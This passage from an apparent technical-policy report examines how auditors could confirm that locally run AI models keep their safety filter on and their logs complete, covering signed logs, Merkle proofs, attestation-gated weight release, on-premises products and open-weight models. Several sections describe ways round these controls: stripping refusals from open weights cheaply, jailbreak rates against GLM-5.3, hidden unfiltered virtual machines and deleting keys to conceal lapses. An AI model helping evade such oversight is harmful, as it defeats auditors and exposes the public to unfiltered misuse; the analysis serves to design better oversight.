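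RFC 9943 was written with software supply chains in mind, but its limits are much the same for AI logs. Registration shows that the firm made a statement but not that it is true, and the firm can register some statements and hold back others. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise people not to accept a statement without a receipt. The connection with PALA-1 is still experimental. Sparysh and Verteletskyi have registered a log only with a test version of such a service, which they ran themselves.

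*Agent Flight Recorder* instead publishes its hashes on a public blockchain. It adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is negligible beside the time a language model takes to answer. The cost of publishing depends mostly on the network and on how many events share one hash. These are the projected fees for 100,000 events, based on 100 test transactions:

| Events per hash | Unprotected period at one event a second | Low-fee network | Ethereum's main network |
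|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The periods would be much longer at the law firm, where a batch of 100 takes about three days to fill at 1,000 events a month. The firm would do better to publish a hash every hour, which would cost about $1.65 a month on the low-fee network. At that price, cost isn't a good reason to leave long gaps, though secrecy or a missing connection might be.

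The firm may not need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* favours one mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. If they have, a transparency service or a timestamping company may be cheaper and simpler. The workstation could even send the auditor a hash every evening, but a separate witness would be better if the two sides later disagreed about what it sent.

None of this works if the firm deliberately sends its hashes late. Even if the auditor reads the log late, someone, or at least a program, must check that each hash arrives on time. If Tuesday's hash is missing, for example, they must notice before the end of the month.

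### Events that nobody recorded

So far, "complete" has meant that the auditor has every record the machine wrote. But the machine may also have failed to record something, and Zhao gives a short proof that signatures, chains and outside witnesses don't solve this. The proof compares a month in which every answer passed the filter with the same month plus one answer that bypassed the filter and left no record. The firm's records are identical in both cases, so if the auditor sees only those records, no rule for judging them can tell the two months apart.

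Zhao's remedy is a second writer, someone outside the audited party's control who keeps a separate record. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent's signed log passes every hash check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. Comparing the two records reveals a discrepancy that the log's hashes could not. It doesn't establish who sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the same account.

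Logs rarely have a second writer. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them only the software that drives the agent wrote the record. The AI models and people who read such records could often name what had gone wrong, in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. When the researchers kept a separate record of what passed between the software and the model, they could find what was missing from the first record or had been added to it.

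This would be hard to copy at the law firm. Other companies have traces of the emails an agent sends and the payments it makes, but not of a brief that a model drafts on a lawyer's screen. The firm also runs its own mail gateway, so the gateway isn't independent in Zhao's sense.

Attestation is a partial substitute. If an attested program is the only route to the model and logs every request, the auditor has some reason to believe that no answers went unrecorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests this as future work and warns that a stolen attestation key would undermine it. This approach also brings back the problem of the second copy of the model, whose answers would not appear in this log.

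A second writer is more useful for detecting violations than for proving good behaviour. A single email shown to have broken the rules refutes the firm's claim, even if half the other records are missing, but the auditor needs evidence about every email to confirm the claim.

### Checking a log without reading it

The firm won't want to hand the auditor a month of questions and answers about its clients. In PALA-1, each record has a short header and a body. The header contains the body's hash, and the chain links only the headers. The firm can therefore encrypt the bodies, and the auditor can check a million records for breaks without the key.

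Besides showing whether the chain is intact, the headers have room for a hash of the model and another of its settings, so an auditor could see that the declared model changed on the 12th. But they also show when the lawyers were working. An outsider who saw a burst of requests on the night before a well-known arrest might infer that the lawyers were involved in the case.

If the auditor wants to read one record, a Merkle tree lets the firm prove that the record belongs to the log without revealing the others. In a log of four records, the firm hashes each record, then combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another. It combines those two into a single root, which it gives to a witness. To prove that record 3 belongs, the firm supplies record 3, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the root from these and checks that it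 matches the witnessed one.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A proof has about 10 hashes for a thousand records and about 20 for a million, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these proofs with a separate encryption key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and learn nothing about the contents of the other 997. This privacy relies on cooperation, though, because the system derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key. A court that obtains that key can open everything in the batch.

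A small sample is likely to miss rare lapses. If 10 of the 1,000 answers bypassed the filter and the auditor opens 30 at random, there is about a 74% chance that the auditor sees none of the 10. It would be better to let the auditor read every verdict, as Schneier and Kelsey's separate keys allow, and use the sample only to test whether the verdicts match the contents.

### Erasing personal data

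A client may ask the firm to delete personal data, while the auditor wants a log that nobody can change. In PALA-1, as in *aiAuthZ*, the chain survives the loss of an entry's contents, but PALA-1 destroys a key instead of the text. If the firm encrypts each client's records with a different key, it can delete one client's key without changing existing log entries. The machine also records that it destroyed a key, so the auditor can distinguish erasure from damage.

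The firm has to plan for erasure when it assigns the keys. If one key covers the whole month, deleting it to erase one client's records would erase everyone's records for that month. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, deleting the key for one event isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the event's key.

Melegassi proposes removing a single detail, such as a name, by replacing it with a hash of the name and a random value. The record stays verifiable, but it still contains the random value, so someone with a list of likely clients could test each name against the hash. Melegassi states that this method doesn't provide confidentiality. Neither PALA-1 nor *Agent Flight Recorder* claims that destroying a key satisfies privacy law. Compliance may also depend on what the remaining details reveal.

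The firm could misuse this power by destroying the key to the records from the afternoon when the filter was off. The auditor would see that the firm had destroyed a key but couldn't read the records. Reading the filter's verdicts therefore shouldn't require a key that the firm can delete.

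## Edge deployments where the provider controls the weights

An auditor reading the law firm's log can't tell whether the firm has a second copy of the model on a laptop. That matters much less if the copy is encrypted and nobody at the firm has the key. Providers of closed models already keep their weights secret, so a provider could send the firm an encrypted file and release the key only to a workstation that attests an approved set-up, including the filter. The firm would then need the filter running to get any answer from the model. This is the best case for attestation, because a failed check stops the model instead of leaving a trace for the auditor to find a month later.

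### From an encrypted file to a working model

In its September 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends releasing the weights only once a verifier has accepted both the attestation and the evidence of where the components came from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from a security company and the developer of Claude, describes how the key itself travels. Put together, the release goes like this:

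1. The provider encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server. The encrypted file can sit on the firm's own disk.
2. The workstation starts a loader program inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
3. The key server sends the loader a random challenge.
4. The loader creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs a report covering the challenge, the measurement and the temporary public key.
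5. The verifier checks the report, and checks the origin of the model, the filter and their settings.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

The workstation's ordinary operating system carries these messages but can't read the key to the weights, because only the loader has the private half of the temporary key pair.

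Checking where each component came from takes more work than checking the machine. Microsoft treats the system that built a component as another machine that must present evidence, and traces the chain back to hardware the verifier accepts. If someone at the firm later changes the filter's settings, the measurement no longer matches the approved one, and the firm can't secretly approve the new settings. Microsoft would put stored data, identities and passwords behind the same check, so an agent running in an altered set-up would lose access to the firm's email as well as to the model.

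These protections don't automatically include a safety filter. Microsoft says that protecting the weights from the machine's owner doesn't restrain a model that someone has manipulated through its normal interface. The provider has to put the filter inside the measured software and ensure that the model can be reached only through it. Nvidia's reference design for closed models on self-hosted machines helps with the second requirement. According to Nvidia's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the protected software leaves out unnecessary packages and disables the interactive logins that an administrator would normally use.

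The challenge in step 3 comes from the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026. An OPAQUE executive says the standard "protects the model from the customer". Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration, however, is only an ordinary Python program that uses invented evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests all check the protocol's logic, and none verifies GPU signatures. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem of stolen attestation keys.

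The provider also has to stop accepting old versions. Suppose the developer fixes a bug in the approved filter in March. If the key server still accepts February's measurement in April, the firm can start February's version, receive the key and keep using the faulty filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a worse form of this, which they call "bring your own vulnerable enclave", in which the attacker starts a withdrawn program with a known security flaw and uses the flaw to reach the decrypted weights.

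They also advise providers to log every use of the key server, to help trace illicit uses. The law firm can't edit that log, so the firm's auditor could usefully compare it with the firm's own records. It could show when each copy of the model started and which version of the filter it loaded. It wouldn't show individual answers, so the auditor couldn't use it to find answers missing from the firm's log.

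### Permission that runs out

A workstation may change after it passes the check, so Microsoft treats the release as a "renewable lease". The workstation has to keep sending new evidence, and the lease ends if that evidence shows a set-up that differs from the approved one.

The length of the lease is a compromise because it sets both the longest internet outage an honest customer can have before the model stops and roughly how long a dishonest customer can keep using a machine that would fail the next check. With a 30-minute lease, a four-hour outage would stop the model for about three and a half hours. With a 31-day lease, the law firm could work offline between audits, but a firm that altered its machine on the 2nd could also keep working offline until the next audit.

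For devices that are often disconnected, Microsoft recommends running risky operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and supply acceptable evidence. Otherwise, the operation should wait until someone can check the device again. Waiting is sensible for a software update but awkward for urgent work, such as a legal brief due that morning.

A workstation that must restart offline also needs a key server within reach, presumably in the firm's own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the model's owner controls the key server and only software rules protect it, whoever hosts the server can decrypt the weights. Putting the key server inside a TEE would help, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key might exist only in encrypted memory, and a power cut would erase it.

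Only the approved software enforces a lease, by stopping the model when the lease expires. Anyone who has already copied the decrypted weights out of the TEE can keep running the model after that, and nobody can revoke the copy the way a chipmaker can revoke a leaked attestation key.

### What the two early projects demonstrated

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, built a small version of this with the start-up Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" who leases a powerful model to a "borrower". The borrower runs the model on their own machines, but the custodian wants to keep the weights hidden, get reliable figures for how much computing the borrower does, and have an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The two organisations packaged a model inside Intel's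 SGX to provide all three, and published the code.

The project showed that the parts could work together. It ran on ordinary processors, not GPUs, and the Future of Life Institute said it wasn't necessarily ready for use because of its speed and because some hardware attacks had not been addressed. The three guarantees didn't include a safety filter, though a custodian could add one to the same protected program. The institute imagined the United States leasing models to allied countries this way. Even a friendly ally has state laboratories, which would make the physical attacks in "Published breaks of trusted hardware" fairly easy.

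Pattern Labs and Anthropic worked out what a full design would need when the model's owner, the person supplying the data and the company running the machines all treat one another as attackers, but they didn't build anything. All three must be able to read the loader's source code, and none of them can simply compile it for the others. The law firm can't be sure that a loader built by the provider doesn't copy client documents, and the provider can't be sure that one built by the company running the machines doesn't copy the weights.

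Pattern Labs and Anthropic list running a model on a customer's premises among the uses, but their standard for the most dangerous models would probably rule that out today. The standard comes from a RAND report on securing model weights, which for such models requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks and keys that never leave it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they promise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that a thief can store encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. A customer could do the same with the encrypted file already on its disk.

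### Closed models on customers' premises

Google sells something close to an edge deployment where the provider controls the weights. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models on Nvidia systems they had bought. Shirodkar says that until then, companies that had to keep their data on site could use only open-source models.

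According to Google Cloud's documentation for the version that stays connected to the internet, the customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and gives Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician then installs the software. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs inside confidential virtual machines. Google attests them continuously over the internet, and if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the machines shut down until it returns.

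This arrangement suits a customer who wants confidentiality more than independence. A law firm, for example, might accept a permanent connection that carries only attestation reports, since its prompts can stay in the building. The arrangement doesn't work where a permanent connection is unavailable, such as on a ship or in a mine. Google also offers an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that this version became generally available while the connected one was still in preview. An air-gapped server can't send Google a heartbeat, so Google must rely on something else, perhaps contracts and carefully chosen customers. The early adopters included several Singaporean government agencies.

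The certified server has fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and DDR5 memory, and Intel lists that generation among those affected by TEE.fail. This doesn't show that anyone can break Google's product, which may have further defences. Registering each server should at least prevent a customer from using a key stolen from another machine, provided Google checks the chip's identity. But the customer owns the registered server and can open it unobserved.

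It's also unclear whether the product gives an outside auditor what the law firm's auditor needs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the release included audit logging and tools for detecting harmful content and enforcing a company's policies, but these are for the customer to use. Google's documentation presents attestation as a way to check the virtual machines and their software environment, and doesn't offer third parties proof that the filter was on.

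Amazon avoids part of the problem by keeping control of the hardware. *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on December 2 that customers could run Claude in their own data centres for the first time. The customer supplies the space and electricity, while Amazon installs and operates the machines. Amazon says its design prevents even its own operators from accessing the models and data on its AI chips. An administrator at the customer's company therefore has no ordinary way to access them, though the machines are on the customer's premises.

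### Who wants the evidence

These products exist because somebody will pay for the evidence, and it usually isn't an auditor.

| Party | What it wants shown | Whom it suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The weights stay secret and the customer keeps to the contract | The customer |
| Customer | Nobody outside reads its data, and the model is the one it paid for | The provider, and perhaps its own staff |
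| Regulator or auditor | The filter ran and the log is complete | The customer, and perhaps the provider |

Microsoft's list of people who rely on the evidence includes customers trying to contain a model's behaviour, publishers protecting their models, and integrators checking their suppliers, but not regulators.

The customer may not want the logs that an auditor needs. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its hosted models, so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. Nvidia says that its protection for Gemini on Blackwell GPUs hides prompts even from the people who operate the infrastructure. The same hardware can prove that a machine keeps a log or that it keeps none, depending on which program the provider approves. A law firm that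 wants confidentiality might well choose a machine that keeps no log, which would leave its auditor without records to review.

The provider's interests match the auditor's more closely, but only in part. Both want the approved software to run. But a provider that loses its weights loses its business, whereas a customer who gets round the filter may do little more than embarrass the provider. The provider is therefore likely to put more effort into protecting its weights than its filter.

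### A hospital, a company fleet and a hostile buyer

Whether the holder of the device will cheat depends on what there is to gain. Suppose an attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and then brings a gain *G*, and that with probability *q* the holder is caught and loses *L*. On average, cheating pays if

*pG* > *C* + *qL*

For a hospital, *G* is small and *L* is very large. A doctor in a hurry might like an unfiltered answer, but patients could sue the hospital, and it could lose its licence. It may even want the evidence to defend itself after an accident, by showing that the system was in its approved state. The lease is the main difficulty, because a ward can't lose a system it relies on whenever the internet has been down for half an hour. The hospital needs either a longer lease or a safe way to work without the model.

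Attestation probably suits a company that manages its employees' laptops best. The company owns the devices and wants the rules enforced, and the employees who might break them usually lack administrator rights and can be dismissed. A laptop can't hold a large model in a TEE, so the company would have to run the model on a server and use the laptops only to reach it, but the server is also easier to guard. If a regulator suspects the company itself, the company is in the same position as the law firm.

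A hostile buyer might purchase one server through a front company to steal the weights. *G* could approach what the model cost to develop. The equipment for the physical attacks described earlier is cheap, so *C* is mainly the price of the server and of some skilled people. *L* is perhaps only a cancelled contract, because the front company can be dissolved after the theft. The buyer has to succeed only once, since the lease and the off-switch have no effect on weights that have already been copied.

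So a provider should worry about who it sells to at least as much as about its cryptography. Google's registration of each server and the technician's visit probably discourage such a buyer somewhat. A provider can also limit *G* by keeping its most valuable models off customers' machines.

A buyer who only wants to misuse the model may find it easier to try wording prompts to get past the filter than to attack the TEE, because even an intact filter misses a lot of misuse.

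### What EU law requires of logs

The EU AI Act is the main law that requires logs of this kind. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

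None of the three articles requires logs to be tamper-resistant. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That would cover an intruder, but an organisation that edits its own log isn't obviously a third party. When a model runs locally, the deployer mostly controls the log, so the duty to keep it falls on the party with the most reason to change it. A plain text file might satisfy the wording of Article 12, but a regulator would have little reason to trust it.

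These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The other high-risk systems, broadly those built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time.

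Many locally run models will never come under these articles. The Act's list covers systems that help courts research and interpret the law, and hospital systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but a private firm's drafting tool probably falls outside it. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that an organisation takes on the obligations of a provider if it substantially modifies somebody else's system or turns it to a high-risk use. A hospital that adapted a general model for triage would therefore be responsible for designing the log as well as keeping it.

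### Filters on personal devices

The AI Act doesn't require tamper-resistant filters on phones or PCs. British politicians have proposed something close to this, but for images rather than language models. In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the British government said it aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, and promised to work with technology companies on it. That winter, members of the House of Lords went further, proposing an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would require phones and tablets supplied in the UK to carry tamper-proof software to stop people recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material.

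The first of these was a policy aim and the second a proposed amendment, so neither by itself obliged manufacturers to do anything. The evidence from Android's leaked keys also suggests that a phone maker could not promise that such a filter would be "tamper-proof". The filter would have some advantages over the law firm's, since it could be part of the operating system and many of the people it is meant to restrain are children with limited technical skill. But an adult who wanted to get round it would have unlimited physical access to the phone, and could also buy an older phone without the filter.

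### Surveillance and control

Such proposals alarm people who care about privacy, because software that inspects everything on a device could report on its owner. Gloria Z favours TEEs but shares this worry, and considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, whether AI governance is the real reason for the loss or a pretext.

Gloria Z replies that an auditor can check the process without reading anyone's conversations. The approved software sends every request through the filter and records the verdict. The hardware attests that this software is running, and the auditor reads the source code. If the filter flags something, a second private system can select a response under its own rules, which outsiders can also inspect. Citizens could also use attestation to verify that government officials aren't using an AI system to spy on them.

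This is a good answer to the claim that oversight requires reading people's messages. But it depends on who decides what the approved software does. Suppose the law firm's filter looks for help with weapons, and next year's version also reports any document that mentions a particular politician. Attestation would confirm that the new version was running as designed. The firm could discover the change only if it could read the code and reproduce the build, and if it then refused the update, the provider could let the lease expire. Gloria Z suggests publishing every release in a public log, which would at least prevent a provider from secretly giving one user a special version. The timing and volume of requests also reveal some information, even when the content stays private.

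The objection about control is older than language models. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that attestation could let companies dictate what software people run on their own computers. He proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the machine produce a report describing whatever software they chose. Remote attackers still couldn't fake a report, and the owner would keep control of the computer. But the law firm's auditor needs a report that the owner can't falsify, since any other report is worthless as evidence against the owner. Better engineering won't resolve this conflict, because the same chip can't meet both demands.

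The conflict is milder when the customer rents a model. The law firm never owned the weights, and it agreed to the conditions before it received the encrypted file. It can still use the workstation for everything else. It can also decline the offer and download a model whose weights are already public. A phone owner has no such choice under a rule that every phone must run a certain filter.

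## Open-weight models

A law firm that doesn't want a provider's encrypted model can download an open-weight one instead. This undermines premise 6, that nobody also runs the model outside the scheme. A second copy of an encrypted model is useless without the provider's key, but a second copy of a public model works as well as the first. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can copy public weights.
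2. A copy runs on any hardware with enough memory and computing power.
3. The filter is a separate program, so people can copy the weights and leave the filter behind.
4. Attestation can therefore show that one installation runs the filter, but not that no other installation exists.

Step 4 would hold even if the trusted hardware were perfect, because valid reports from the workstation, however many there are, are evidence only about that workstation and not about a lawyer's laptop.

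Sokhansanj argues that most AI rules assume an identifiable company controls who uses a model, but no such company controls the use of a local copy. Developers, distributors and users also tend to assume that somebody else has dealt with safety, and so don't take responsibility for it themselves.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes much the same argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as persistent and irreversible. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

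### How far open models trail

How much this matters depends on what the public models can do. In July 2025, Sokhansanj wrote that local models were "just months behind" the best proprietary ones. The gap is still about the same, although both have improved a great deal since.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

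Governments have paid particular attention to hacking. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, both tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it six to seven months behind on hacking.

| What the test measured | Open model | How much earlier a closed model reached that level |
|---|---|---|
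| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| General ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so its July result was an improvement for open models. But Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different test, and by Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

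AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because people defending computer systems can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But the lag is only a few months, which is a short time to repair a country's software.

These tests measure what a model can do, not how often criminals use it. Sokhansanj points out that misuse of local models is hard to trace, so much of the evidence about their risks comes from studies of closed models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed groups had tried to use GPT-4 for hacking. If those groups had run a model on their own machines, neither company would have had records of it.

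### Stopping the copies

Encrypting the weights helps because the first step fails if they never become public. Publication is very hard to reverse. Sokhansanj describes a model trained on one of the most hateful sections of the website 4chan. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, quickly took it down, but people could still download it elsewhere.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay like this gives defenders a little time but doesn't increase the developer's control after the weights are released.

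Many developers attach a licence to their models that forbids harmful uses. Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce these licences, partly because copyright may not cover model weights. In practice, companies enforce such terms by cutting off a customer's access to their servers, which doesn't stop someone who has a local copy.

A government could ban open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. A ban would reduce the number of new open models but wouldn't remove those already released. It would also have to work across borders, since the leading open model is Chinese. Sokhansanj observes that even China's internet controls can do little about a model that arrives on a portable drive.

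A ban would also take away benefits of open models, such as confidentiality and access to a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to fit on the phone.

### Hardware that can run a copy

The second step depends on the size of the model. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter it would need 550 gigabytes of memory. Sokhansanj tested local models on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes, which is a lot for a laptop but less than a quarter of what Ergo needs. A lawyer is unlikely to have hardware at home that can run the best open models.

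Smaller models fit easily. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, would take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Epoch AI scores it at 140.8, close to the 142.0 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a flagship closed model from six months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 from the previous August. Flash is a hosted version of a model with only 35 billion parameters, which would need about 18 gigabytes. Flash's score has a wide margin of error, and a general index can hide weaknesses, but a model of that quality would be more than adequate for drafting a legal brief.

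So if the model is fairly small, the copying argument applies to anyone with a good laptop, and if it's one of the largest, to anyone who owns or can rent a suitable server. The size of the largest models offers some protection, but that protection is likely to shrink as developers fit more ability into fewer parameters.

### Leaving the filter behind

Some safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who copies the weights copies that training too. In Sokhansanj's informal test from May 2025, local models mostly refused to produce violent political content, except for a version of Qwen3 that someone had retrained to remove its limits. Local models were much more willing to write election disinformation, which nearly all the hosted models refused to do.

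Removing a model's refusals takes little money or time. Sokhansanj cites researchers who, with 2024 technology, almost completely removed them from models with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Another group needed one hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly all the unsafe requests it had originally refused. The models stayed about as capable as before. In 2026, AISI judged that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes models refuse.

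The safeguards on open-weight models may be easy to get around. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Researchers at Anthropic found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports these results. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so one might discount the comparison somewhat. But AISI has no such interest, and its tests of other open models support the same conclusion.

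The third step would fail only if the model's safeguards survived retraining. A developer could also try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal if its safeguards are removed. This seems more promising for knowledge with few legitimate uses than for hacking, because the skills used to break into systems are also used to repair them. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could reduce the risk.

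### A second virtual machine on the same server

An unapproved copy can run on the same computer as the approved one. Suppose the law firm's workstation runs the approved filter and model in one confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with the same model and no filter. Gloria Z explains that neither virtual machine can access information about the other, because each is isolated. That isolation protects the approved machine from interference, but it also prevents it from detecting the unapproved one.

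Gloria Z calls this a gaping hole in the plan to use attestation for AI treaties. An attestation report covers one deployment and not everything the chip does. A data centre could submit reports that appear to account for all its chips while it used 1% of its computing power for something else. With 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, that 1% adds up:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second

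10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate. The calculation assumes that the chips run at full speed the whole time, which they rarely do. 10^24 is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train its V3.2 model.

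The estimate addresses the worry that a country might secretly train a powerful model in a data centre. The law firm has a much easier task, because somebody else has already trained the model. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token. In theory, 1% of a GPU of this kind could produce about 600 tokens a second. Memory speed would reduce that considerably, but the hidden copy would still be fast enough for one lawyer.

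In a data centre, inspectors have other ways to look for hidden work. They could measure electricity use and network traffic, whose patterns differ between training and ordinary use. They could have a GPU run a quick calculation with the declared model's weights, which it couldn't finish in time if it had something else in memory. They could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs to check whether the operator had exaggerated how much computing they took. Gloria Z thinks these methods might work in combination, but lists the completeness of the declarations among the problems with no settled design.

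All of these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. An inspector could probably install a meter at the law firm, but not in every employee's home.

### Chips that refuse to run some models

If nobody can recall the weights, perhaps the hardware could block them from running, which would make the second step fail. Three proposals would move some of the enforcement into the chip.

Under offline licensing, a chip would have a limited allowance of computing. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its holder loaded a new licence signed by an authorised issuer. The holder could load the licence from a portable drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more ambitious proposal, would use a secure processor beside the AI chip to check each job against agreed rules and block jobs that broke them. The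 parties could update the rules later.

The third proposal appeared online in 2026 under the title *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* It compares AI models to websites, which obtain certificates to show that they encrypt visitors' data. A GPU would not load a model without a safety certificate. Nvidia would put the check into CUDA, the closed-source software that programs use to run calculations on its GPUs.

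| Proposal | What the chip would check | Lead time | Chips already sold | Research and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Whether the holder has a licence for more computing | Long if it needs new hardware | Unaffected, unless new firmware can add the check and owners install it | Owners can run any model, but depend on the licence issuer |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether a job obeys the agreed rules | Long, because it needs new hardware | Unaffected | Depends on the rules, which may change after the sale |
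| Certificates for models | Whether the model has a safety certificate | Perhaps one software release | Affected only if owners update | Harmless modified models may not run |

Gloria Z notes that fitting hardware proposals such as offline licensing and flexible guarantees to existing hardware is a major challenge, and that research on these proposals emphasises their long lead times. Even if every new chip had such a check from tomorrow, the law firm's current workstation could still run today's open models for as long as it worked.

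Offline licensing could limit how much computing a buyer does, which would be useful against smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show an auditor whether the model runs with a filter. The chip would only count operations, so the firm could use its whole allowance on an unfiltered model. Flexible guarantees could in principle require the filter, but the secure processor would have to withstand attacks by an owner with tools and plenty of time, which current server TEEs don't.

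Certificates would be quicker to introduce, but issuing them requires determining what is safe, and according to the proposal, nobody knows how to do this reliably. The proposed alternative is to check that a model is the developer's original version. GLM-5.3 would pass that test, even though Fasano and colleagues found its original safeguards easy to get around. The check would also block people who had adapted a model for harmless reasons. To spare researchers and hobbyists, the proposal would apply it only to dangerously powerful models.

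That exemption creates another difficulty because the GPU would have to detect when it is running a powerful model. A chip processes a model as a large collection of numbers to multiply, much as it does a weather simulation. The software could check for a label in the file, but people could change the label. It could also compare the model against a list of known models, but a small change to the weights might be enough to prevent a match.

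Owners could also use other hardware. Sokhansanj ran local models on a MacBook using Apple's software, so a check in Nvidia's software wouldn't have affected those tests. The proposal is more persuasive for larger models. New Nvidia GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, and running a huge model on a cluster of older GPUs costs more. A check in new chips could therefore make the most capable open models more expensive to misuse, even if it didn't affect small ones.

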